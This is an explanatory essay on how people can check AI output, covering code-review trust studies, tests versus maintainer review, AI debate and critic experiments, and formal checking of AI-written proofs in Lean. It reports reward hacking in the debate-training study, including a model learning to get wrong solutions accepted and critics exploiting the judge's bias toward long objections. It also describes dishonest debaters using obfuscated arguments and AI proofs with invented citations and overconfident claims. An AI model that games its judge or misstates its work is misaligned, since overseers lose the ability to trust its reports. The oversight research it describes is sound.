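In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people AI recommendations to accept or reject real code changes. People trusted and agreed with the AI least when they saw only its recommendation. They agreed most often, 89% of the time, when they also saw its review comments. Adding detailed explanations within the code raised trust to its highest level (3.99 out of 5) but did not raise agreement further. Trust and agreement don't measure whether people made the right decision, since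 the AI may have been wrong.

If an AI reports a bug, running the program on an input that triggers the bug confirms the report, but such an input can be hard to find. In *WitnessGym* (2026), Codex, the best of six coding agents, found one in 68.9% of cases, and Claude Code did so in 59.4%. A failed search therefore does not show that the program is free of the bug.

### What running a program cannot settle

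Passing tests does not guarantee that an agent's code is correct, because a test covers only the inputs it tries. The training experiments showed that models can learn to pass the simple tests that evaluators write, and tests written by the AI that wrote the code may reflect the same misunderstandings. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that some developers nevertheless treat passing tests as a guarantee.

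Fuzz testing runs a program on random inputs, which can reach cases that nobody thought of. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) used it on AI-written versions of existing utility programs and found some failures, but fewer than in the human-written versions. Fuzz testing is good at revealing crashes, which need no interpretation. However, a program that returns a wrong answer without crashing will pass unless the test specifies the right one.

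An assertion can do this, but even a correct assertion may not be enough. The correct assertion for `common` requires that every number in the result appear in both lists and that the result be sorted and have no repeats. An empty list always meets these conditions, so a program that always returned one would pass. Kaufman and colleagues call an assertion correct if it never rejects a right result, and treat how many wrong results it catches as a separate question.

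*Unclear requirements* are a different problem. Suppose someone asks only for "the numbers two lists have in common". Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 1, 4], the person might want [1] or [1, 1], and running the program shows only which one it returns. In the experiment by Ferdowsi and colleagues, many participants assumed that the program for the dog table had to work only on that table, whereas the letter program had to work on any text. The instructions did not explicitly say so. Someone has to settle such questions before a test can have a correct answer.

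Tests also can't easily measure *maintainability*, which is how easily other people can understand and change the code later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time. METR's researchers then examined 15 of its attempts and judged that none was ready to be merged into the project.

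Four of those 15 passed all the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its core function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that these four needed another 26 minutes of work on average, compared with 42 minutes for all 15. The tests therefore helped show how close the code was to being usable, but they were not enough to decide whether to accept it.

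The second comparison was larger and used the projects' own maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. That figure allows for disagreement among maintainers, who approved only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had merged.

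The maintainers' reasons included functional errors they found by reading, such as broken code elsewhere and failure to fix the original problem, as well as poor style. The tests seem to have rejected valid changes only rarely, doing so for one of the 27 issues in a small sample. Failing the tests was therefore good evidence against a change, much stronger than passing them was in its favor.

These results favour reading the code rather than trusting an AI's explanation of it. The maintainers compared each change with their own knowledge of the project, which did not come from the AI. They could not run the tests themselves, but METR told them the changes had passed, so they had both the test results and their own reading of the code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after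 the maintainer's comments.

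## Experiments with opposing AI arguments

A reader who cannot look up a claim or run a program can still ask a second AI to argue against the first. The second AI may notice omissions and false steps that the reader would miss, and the reader then only has to decide which side made the better case. If that were enough, people could rely on AI arguments without outside evidence.

### How a debate works

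Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed such contests as a way to train AI systems that are more capable than the people supervising them. A typical debate runs as follows:

1. Two equally capable AIs receive a question and opposite answers to defend.
2. Each makes an opening argument.
3. For a few more rounds, each reads what the other has written and replies.
4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, chooses an answer. In training, the AI that defended it earns the reward.

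The proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false claim gives the opponent something to attack, and one exposed falsehood may lose the debate. If judges do react that way, an AI trained to win should learn to avoid false claims. GPT-3.5's opposing explanations disagreed about Joe Torre's place in career wins. Two debaters who disagreed like this could challenge each other's figures, but that would help the judge only if one of them could back up its own.

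In theory, a judge with little computing power can use a debate between perfect debaters to settle questions far too hard for it to solve alone, much as a verifier does in an interactive proof, but real debaters are not perfect. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had tried debate only on a simple image task when they wrote that finding out whether it works with human judges would take a great deal of research.

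### Debates judged by people

In the first experiments, reading opposing arguments did not help people answer questions more accurately. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people one argument for each of two answers. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments. Hired writers, not AIs, wrote the arguments in both. In the follow-up, 16 judges had five minutes per judgment and could look at the story and excerpts from it. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly without the arguments and 72.2% with them. They answered 17.5% incorrectly without the arguments and 20.7% with them, and abstained on the rest. Neither difference was significant.

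In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about stories they could not read. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debating team, had read the story and could show the judge short quotations from it. Other judges instead questioned a single adviser who defended the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement that researchers call *consultancy*. Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, whereas in a debate an opponent can supply it.

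When GPT-4 replaced the students, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with 78% accuracy after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges sided with it 74% of the time when it was right and only 13% when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 5.7. Human advisers defending wrong answers were more skilful and fooled the judges 40% of the time. If half of the human advisers were right, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed the honest ones about 88% of the time, a ratio of only 2.2. Convincing a judge was therefore much weaker evidence that a human adviser was right than that GPT-4 was right.

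AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and another model pick the most persuasive. Human judges who could not see the story were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. People who can read the story without a time limit get at least 89% of such questions right. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. Judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, which fits the training experiments, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the opponent.

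### What the verified quotations contributed

In both experiments the judge could not read the story, but software checked the debaters' quotations against it and marked the genuine ones. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only those. The debates therefore contained some outside evidence, though it was not fully independent, because the AIs chose what to quote, as GopherCite did. In a debate, however, the opponent can quote a sentence that the first debater left out, which counters selective quoting.

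Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. When the debaters could write arguments but had no verified quotations, the judge became less accurate, because it was easier to lie for the wrong answer. When they could only quote, the judge did much better than with quotations and arguments together. So the arguments, which are supposed to help the judge interpret the evidence, made the wrong answer easier to defend. Both effects also appeared with a single adviser. No human judges took part in this test, so people might respond differently.

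Khan and colleagues caution that without verified quotations, a debater could invent another story in which the wrong answer is correct, and a judge who had never seen the real story could not tell. They expect useful debates to rely on evidence that the judge can verify, such as trusted sources, data or experimental results.

In a later experiment on real controversies, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) also gave the debaters sources to cite. They recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease, with GPT-4o arguing from reference documents. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single AI adviser. Going by the detailed results, judges ended up agreeing with the single adviser about 84% of the time when it was right and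 63% when it was wrong. Their rate of agreement with a wrong adviser is close to the 60% calculated for the explanation group in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, though here the judges could question the AI.

### Debates in which nothing is hidden

Hiding a text from the judge is an artificial way to make the debaters better informed. In practice, a more capable AI may see the same problem as the user and be better at solving it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations on nine tasks, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy overall, but consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time.

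On the tasks with a hidden article, most judges did better with a debate than with nothing, but every judge did best when it could read the article. On tasks where nothing was hidden, such as mathematics and logic, debate had little or no advantage over having the judge answer alone. It helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and reduced the accuracy of both the weakest judge and the judge that was as strong as the debaters.

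*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But a chatbot normally defends an answer it chose itself. When Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases where the adviser defended its own choice, judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio was about 1. When an opponent argued against that choice, judges were slightly less accurate if the choice was right and much more accurate if it was wrong. An opponent is therefore most useful when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm.

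*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test with people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known science and technology, with no hidden text and no quotation tool. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

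The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random answers after the debate would have raised its score. The group's percentages correspond to 92 judges, too few to distinguish 57.6% from guessing. Combining the judges' verdicts in small groups, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Unlike in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, more confident judges were right more often. In this group and another that had read the same kind of debate, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those from judges who were at least 75% confident.

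The table below gives the results with human judges. If a judge sides with the right debater with probability *a*, and so with the wrong one with probability 1 − *a*, the likelihood ratio of a verdict is *a* / (1 − *a*). For the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, it is the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones.

| Study and debaters | Outside material the judge saw | Correct without arguments | Correct with a single adviser | Correct with debate | Likelihood ratio with debate |
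|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, human writers | The story, for up to five minutes, and excerpts | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% | 3.5 |
| Michael and colleagues, students | Verified quotations | Not tested | 74% | 84% | 5.3 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Verified quotations | Not tested | 80% | 78% | 3.5 |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% | 7.3 |
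| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | Citations of reference documents | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% | 2.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% | 1.4 |

The questions and judges differed too much for the table to prove that outside material explains the differences in results. For example, a person with a firm opinion about COVID-19 is harder to correct than someone who has never heard of the story being debated. Still, the only debates without outside material produced the weakest verdicts, which is consistent with the test without quotations.

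Reading the debates did not consistently help AI judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant. The models had less to learn than the people did because they already knew most of the facts. Debate can also fail to help judges who know too little. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an experiment by Rein in which AIs debated code for human judges who had never programmed. The results were mostly negative, and the paper repeats an earlier suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

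### Training with an opponent

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained on the judge's verdicts, although debate was originally proposed as a training method. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that such training made an AI judge more accurate, but they tested this only on questions about stories hidden from the judge.

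Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate on competition-style mathematics problems that the judge, a weaker model, could see. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to write solutions and rewarded it when the judge accepted them. The model soon learned to get wrong solutions accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. In a second version, the model also learned to act as a critic and earned reward in that role when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge remained about as good at recognising correct solutions. When the model was trained on the true answers, its accuracy reached 77.3%.

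Avoiding the decline matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop the training. The method succeeded only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Training rewards an opponent for exploiting the judge's weaknesses, just as it rewards the AI that the opponent is supposed to check.

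### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules but could not fix what researchers call the *obfuscated arguments* problem. A dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find, and the other debater can't expose the error without finding it.

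Suppose N is the product of two unknown 1,000-digit primes, and a debater claims that N is prime. Any number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root. So the debater divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and asserts separately that each range contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but neither debater can tell which. If they could, they could factor N by repeating the process on smaller and smaller ranges, and nobody can factor numbers of this size.

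A standard test shows the opponent that N is not prime. But to win the debate, it has to identify the wrong assertion, and its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 1,000. The judge can't reject all arguments of this form, because if N were prime, all 1,000 assertions would be true and the argument would look the same.

Here the judge could also run the standard test, and this independent evidence would settle the matter without a debate. The problem is serious when no such test exists, for example when the opponent is right because of long experience that it cannot turn into a short proof.

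Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits the question into smaller ones and answers each. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each answer is right. The prover gains only by challenging a probability that is clearly too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give every answer a probability of 99.9%. One of the answers is false, but the prover doesn't know which, so it can't choose a probability to challenge and gains nothing from the bad argument.

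The guarantee assumes stability, which means that a true answer has some supporting argument whose conclusion does not change if the probabilities are slightly wrong. The argument from 1,000 ranges is not stable. Even if N were prime, independent probabilities of 99.9% would give only a 37% chance that all the assertions hold (0.999 to the power of 1,000). An honest prover would need a stable argument, and some true claims may not have one. Such guarantees also apply only to debaters that have learned to play close to their best, and no experiment has yet established that debaters have done so.

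### Critics that point to errors

Often a reader only needs a second AI to point out what is wrong with an answer, not to defend the opposite one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that models could help people notice flaws in the models' own answers. Finding flaws became harder as the models improved. People could find nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the worst models' answers but in more than 30% of the best models' answers. Better answers contain fewer flaws, which must explain some of that increase, so it does not show that the remaining flaws were better hidden.

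OpenAI later trained a critic for computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that the critic found more bugs than people paid to review code, and that evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The 63% measures approval, so it is weaker evidence than the bug counts. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. However, it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject correct code. Reviewers who worked with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, with fewer false alarms.

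Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how often AI judges accepted wrong solutions and rejected correct ones on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model solved a problem and defended its solution, and a critic could agree or disagree. The judge saw the full problem and solution. In three of five combinations of models, the critic lowered the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. In the other two, the critic made no difference. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

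The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge also checked its objections. In the two unsuccessful combinations, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked the solutions much less often once a critic was present, and treated the objection as one more opinion to summarise. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always occurred together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered more.

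In the successful combinations, critics often gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. People can use the same kind of objection. Suppose a critic writes that the faulty assertion about `common` "may mishandle repeated numbers". The programmer has two opinions to weigh, and the critic may have invented the problem. If the critic instead names the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the programmer can run the code and see a correct result fail the assertion. Running the code would also expose an invented bug, however persuasively the critic described it.

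## Mathematical proofs: expert reading compared with formal checking

A theorem usually covers infinitely many cases, so no number of successful examples can establish it, and mathematicians rely on the proof. When an AI proves a theorem, its justification is therefore also the evidence, but only for a reader who has checked every step. Someone who has checked 49 of 50 steps may know very little about whether the theorem is true, because an error in the remaining step could invalidate the proof.

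Disproofs are often easier to check than proofs. The Jacobian conjecture implies that a map defined by polynomials never sends two points to the same place if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map, is the same nonzero number everywhere. In July 2026, L. Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, records that others verified it within a day using Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs. They only had to confirm that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place.

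### One wrong step in a fluent proof

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems that they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) summarises expert referees' reports on the AI solutions. One problem concerned a quantity that spreads like heat while random noise disturbs it. The question was whether this process has at most one *invariant distribution*, a probability distribution that stays the same over time.

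ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof that it does. The model correctly showed that an invariant distribution exists, which was the easy part. To show that there is only one, it cited a published result as if it held for every starting state. The result holds only for *almost every* starting state, which allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero.

A simpler, invented process shows why the exceptions matter. A marker sits somewhere between 0 and 1. At each step it jumps to a random point in that range, unless it is exactly at 0, where it stays forever. A jump lands exactly on 0 with probability zero, so from almost every starting point the marker keeps jumping, and its position has an even distribution that further steps leave unchanged. This is one invariant distribution. A marker that starts at 0 has a second, because it is always at 0. Someone who treated "almost every"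 starting point as "every" would wrongly conclude that there is only one invariant distribution.

In the First Proof problem, ChatGPT's conclusion happened to be true. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved it by another method, and a different AI system also proved it. But ChatGPT's argument did not prove it, and all three referees rejected the solution. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. Someone who looked up the cited result would have seen the word "almost", but would also have needed to know that the whole proof depended on it.

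### Referees' verdicts on AI proofs

First Proof's first batch, in February 2026, consisted of ten lemmas, small theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to larger results. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet* reports that in the organisers' own trials, AI models wrote a confident proof of every lemma, but only two were correct. The models' confidence was therefore no evidence that a proof was correct.

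OpenAI spent about a week running an unreleased model on the lemmas, with feedback from experts, and posted all ten attempts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days after the attempts, listed only five as likely correct. OpenAI's reviewers had the entire proof for problem 2 but wrongly judged it likely correct. The company changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis.

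The second batch, in June 2026, worked more like journal review. Abouzaid and colleagues ran four AI systems on ten new problems. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were academic *harnesses*, programs that call existing models many times to solve one problem. One harness lost a solution to a technical fault, which left 39 solutions. Thirty experts, three for each problem, refereed them without being told which system had written them. Two or three referees read each solution, and editors combined their recommendations into a single grade.

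| Grade | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Major revisions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Rejected | 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 19 |

An error counted as minor if the referee was sure an expert could fix it without anyone having to check the correction. Referees also could not rate a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. So in 17 of the 39 solutions (44%) the mathematics was right or nearly right. All four systems passed on one problem, where each disproved a statement by giving a counterexample. Momus did worst, but technical faults had corrupted some of its runs.

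The referees seldom disagreed. The editors' summaries describe a unanimous recommendation for at least 21 solutions and a clear split for two. In one, a referee asked for minor wording changes to a solution that the other referee thought essentially flawless. In the other, the referees debated whether to reject the solution because of a gap or only ask for major revisions. Neither dispute was about whether a step was wrong. The referees met in person and could ask each other mathematical questions, so their verdicts were not completely independent.

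Many of the failed solutions went through routine steps in meticulous detail and then passed over the hard ones. One covered the crucial step in a vague paragraph that appealed to "standard arguments", which were not sufficient. Another relied on a claim about matroids, a kind of combinatorial structure, and cited two works for it, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

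Checking only part of a proof is unreliable. If one step in a 50-step proof is wrong and a reader checks ten at random, the chance of finding it is 20%. A reader with limited knowledge is less likely to find it, because they check the steps that are easy to follow, and those are the ones the AI handled well. Some theoretical methods let a verifier check a proof by sampling a few symbols, but they work only because the prover first rewrites the proof so that any error affects much of it.

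A reader can sometimes find a gap in a proof by looking up its citations instead of following the argument. ChatGPT's attempt at a geometry problem quoted a theorem nearly equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem. That paper contains no such statement. Another system invented a definition and credited it to a paper that predates the concept. The referees found missing or wrong references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions, though the harnesses had tried to check their citations.

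Five of the 19 rejected solutions included an admission that they were incomplete, although one then continued as if it were complete. Such an admission is useful evidence because inventing one would not help an AI get its answer accepted.

The referees could also consult a human solution, which does not exist for an open problem. On two of the problems Momus tried to prove a false statement, and anyone with the human solution could reject those attempts without finding the faulty step. First Proof graded the solutions, not the referees, so it does not give a false positive rate for expert reading. Abouzaid and colleagues planned a third batch, with a similar process, for August to October 2026.

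### What Lean checks

Mathematicians have long relied on results they have not checked themselves. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", which Lean, introduced in 2013, helps to relieve. In Lean, an author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. This is one way to state and prove that 391 is not prime:

```
theorem not_prime : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 391 :=
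  ⟨17, 23, by decide⟩
```

The first line is the *statement* that there are two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 391. The second line is the *proof*, which gives the numbers 17 and 23 and tells Lean to check the three conditions by calculation. If the proof gave 17 and 24 instead, Lean would report an error.

Longer proofs work the same way. Lean turns each one into a completely detailed object called a proof term, and a relatively small program, the *kernel*, checks that every part of the term follows the rules of the logic. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that people have to trust the kernel but not whatever produced the term. If the kernel is sound, it never accepts an invalid proof of the formal statement.

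Formalising a paper used to take too much work for most mathematicians. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that AI has made it practical, and gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow. Formal checking is therefore becoming an option for ordinary papers as well as famous theorems.

### Whether the formal theorem is the right one

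The kernel cannot check whether the statement expresses what its author meant. If the example above left out the two "greater than 1" conditions, Lean would still accept the proof that 391 is a product of two numbers. But it would also accept a proof of the same statement for 389, which is prime, because 389 is 1 times 389. The theorem about 391 would be true and correctly proved, but it would not show that 391 is composite.

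*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project, gives an example of a different kind of mistake. The post translates Fermat's Last Theorem as the assertion that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This formal statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will pass. Errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, because the proof passes and only a person who reads the statement can tell that it is the wrong one.

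In OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026, Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, without restrictions. However, the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive result, but it is not the conjecture. Of the 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who saw that a paper came with Lean code and did not open the file could easily assume that the code included the main theorem.

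Someone who knows Lean can usually compare a short formal statement with the paper easily, but this becomes hard when the statement depends on new definitions. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains definitions that human experts have carefully checked, but it does not yet cover everything. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

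The company Axiom has used AI to formalise a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. To know what the theorem means, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. This makes sense because the theorem is that the list is complete, and a mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. The reasoning is weaker when an AI can change its definitions until a proof succeeds.

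In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow that includes an external force. Liu notes that critics disputed whether the formal statement faithfully captures the informal one, a question that more lines of proof cannot settle.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour formalising mathematics on a large scale but oppose doing it as fast as possible. They expect that a poorly done effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

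### Running the check

Code that comes with a paper is evidence only once somebody has run it. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, it asked Buzzard to look at the result. His computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. Buzzard also recommends isolating such code from the rest of the computer, because an AI-written program could in theory delete files. Lean allows authors to assume statements as axioms, so a checker also has to look at which axioms a proof uses.

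The kernel can contain mistakes. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding vulnerabilities in it. He published two analyses of such problems in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command rechecks a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of these kernels under close human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel is consistent. A second version of that kernel, in another programming language, protects against bugs in the software that builds the first. A false theorem could pass every kernel only by exploiting a fault in each, which is much less likely than a fault in one.

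### OpenAI's releases of August and October 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems, with Lean proofs of all ten, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about infinite-dimensional algebras. Willison (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that the main result of each problem had seen no progress for at least a decade, and notes that each solution cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success. This selection would matter when estimating the model's capability, but it does not weaken the ten proofs, because the validity of a formally checked proof does not depend on how many other problems the model failed to solve.

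The second release was much larger. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had attempted. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction that used that argument. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying hypotheses. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised and suspected that people would find more errors.

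None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to Xena, so no formal check had failed. This is only weak evidence for formal checking, because a single error caused all three withdrawals and about 55% of the papers had no code. An error in a random paper would probably have been in one without code even if Lean made no difference. A better reason to trust a formal check is that a sign error in a formal proof leaves a step that does not follow, and the kernel rejects it.

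How much a reader can trust one of these papers depends on whether it has code and whether anyone has checked that code. If the paper has no code, somebody has to read its proof like any other argument. If it has code that nobody has compiled and compared with the paper, the code is a promising sign. Buzzard says people have not yet done all the tests for many of the papers, though he has no reason to expect any to fail. Once the tests pass, the theorem is as secure as anything in mathematics, even if the written version contains mistakes.

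### AI readers

Experts cannot quickly read hundreds of specialised papers, so mathematicians have started to use AI to look for errors. Liu and collaborators developed OSVerify, a tool that divides the work between two agents. One breaks the proof into pieces and flags possible errors. The other examines each one and classifies it as a false alarm, a minor error or a substantial one. The design relies on an observation from earlier research that models can often correct an error they could not find once they are shown where it is.

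The developers measured false positive rates on proofs already known to be valid or invalid. They chose fairly weak models to imitate problems that a model can't reliably handle, and allowed each method to reject no more than 5% of valid proofs. The figures below are the share of invalid proofs accepted under that limit.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
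| One AI judge | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Vote among 16 judgments | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| OSVerify with a trained second agent | 10% | 17% | 38% |

The entries of 100% mean that a single judge could stay within the limit only by accepting every proof. OSVerify did far better, but it still passed 42% of invalid proofs on the First Proof problems. A valid proof was therefore only about 2.3 times as likely to pass as an invalid one (at least 95 / 42), so a pass is weak evidence for a theorem.

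Liu reports that, with stronger models, the tool found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on prominent problems, including the Kakeya problem in four dimensions. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions of all eleven papers held after revision.

In another case, several leading models checked an early draft of a number theory proof over twelve rounds and found nothing wrong. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places and suggested repairs. In a different manuscript, the tool found a second fatal error after the first had been repaired and three further AI reviews had approved the new version. Liu is reporting successes of his own project, and these cases don't measure how many errors the tool misses. Still, they show that a clean review by a strong model, even after many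 repetitions, is poor evidence that a proof is correct.

The eleven preprints also show that a mistake in a proof does not refute the theorem. A wrong proof leaves the theorem roughly as likely to be true as it was before anyone wrote the proof, which may be quite likely if experts already believed it or if the method is sound apart from one repairable step. The experts who read these papers could judge whether the error was repairable, whereas a formal check of the original argument would have shown only that a step failed.

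### What expert reading still supplies

Even a complete formal check leaves out much of what mathematicians want to know about a result, including whether it is new. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems posed by Paul Erdős, and another AI system formalised them in Lean. The proof for one of them, number 397, was valid, but Liu notes that the problem had already appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team, so it had not been open.

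First Proof's referees also recognised originality. The successful solution to the problem about random noise used a different method from the human one and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. Another solution did not fully solve a probability problem, but it proved a family of cases that the referees considered new, and they asked for only minor revisions.

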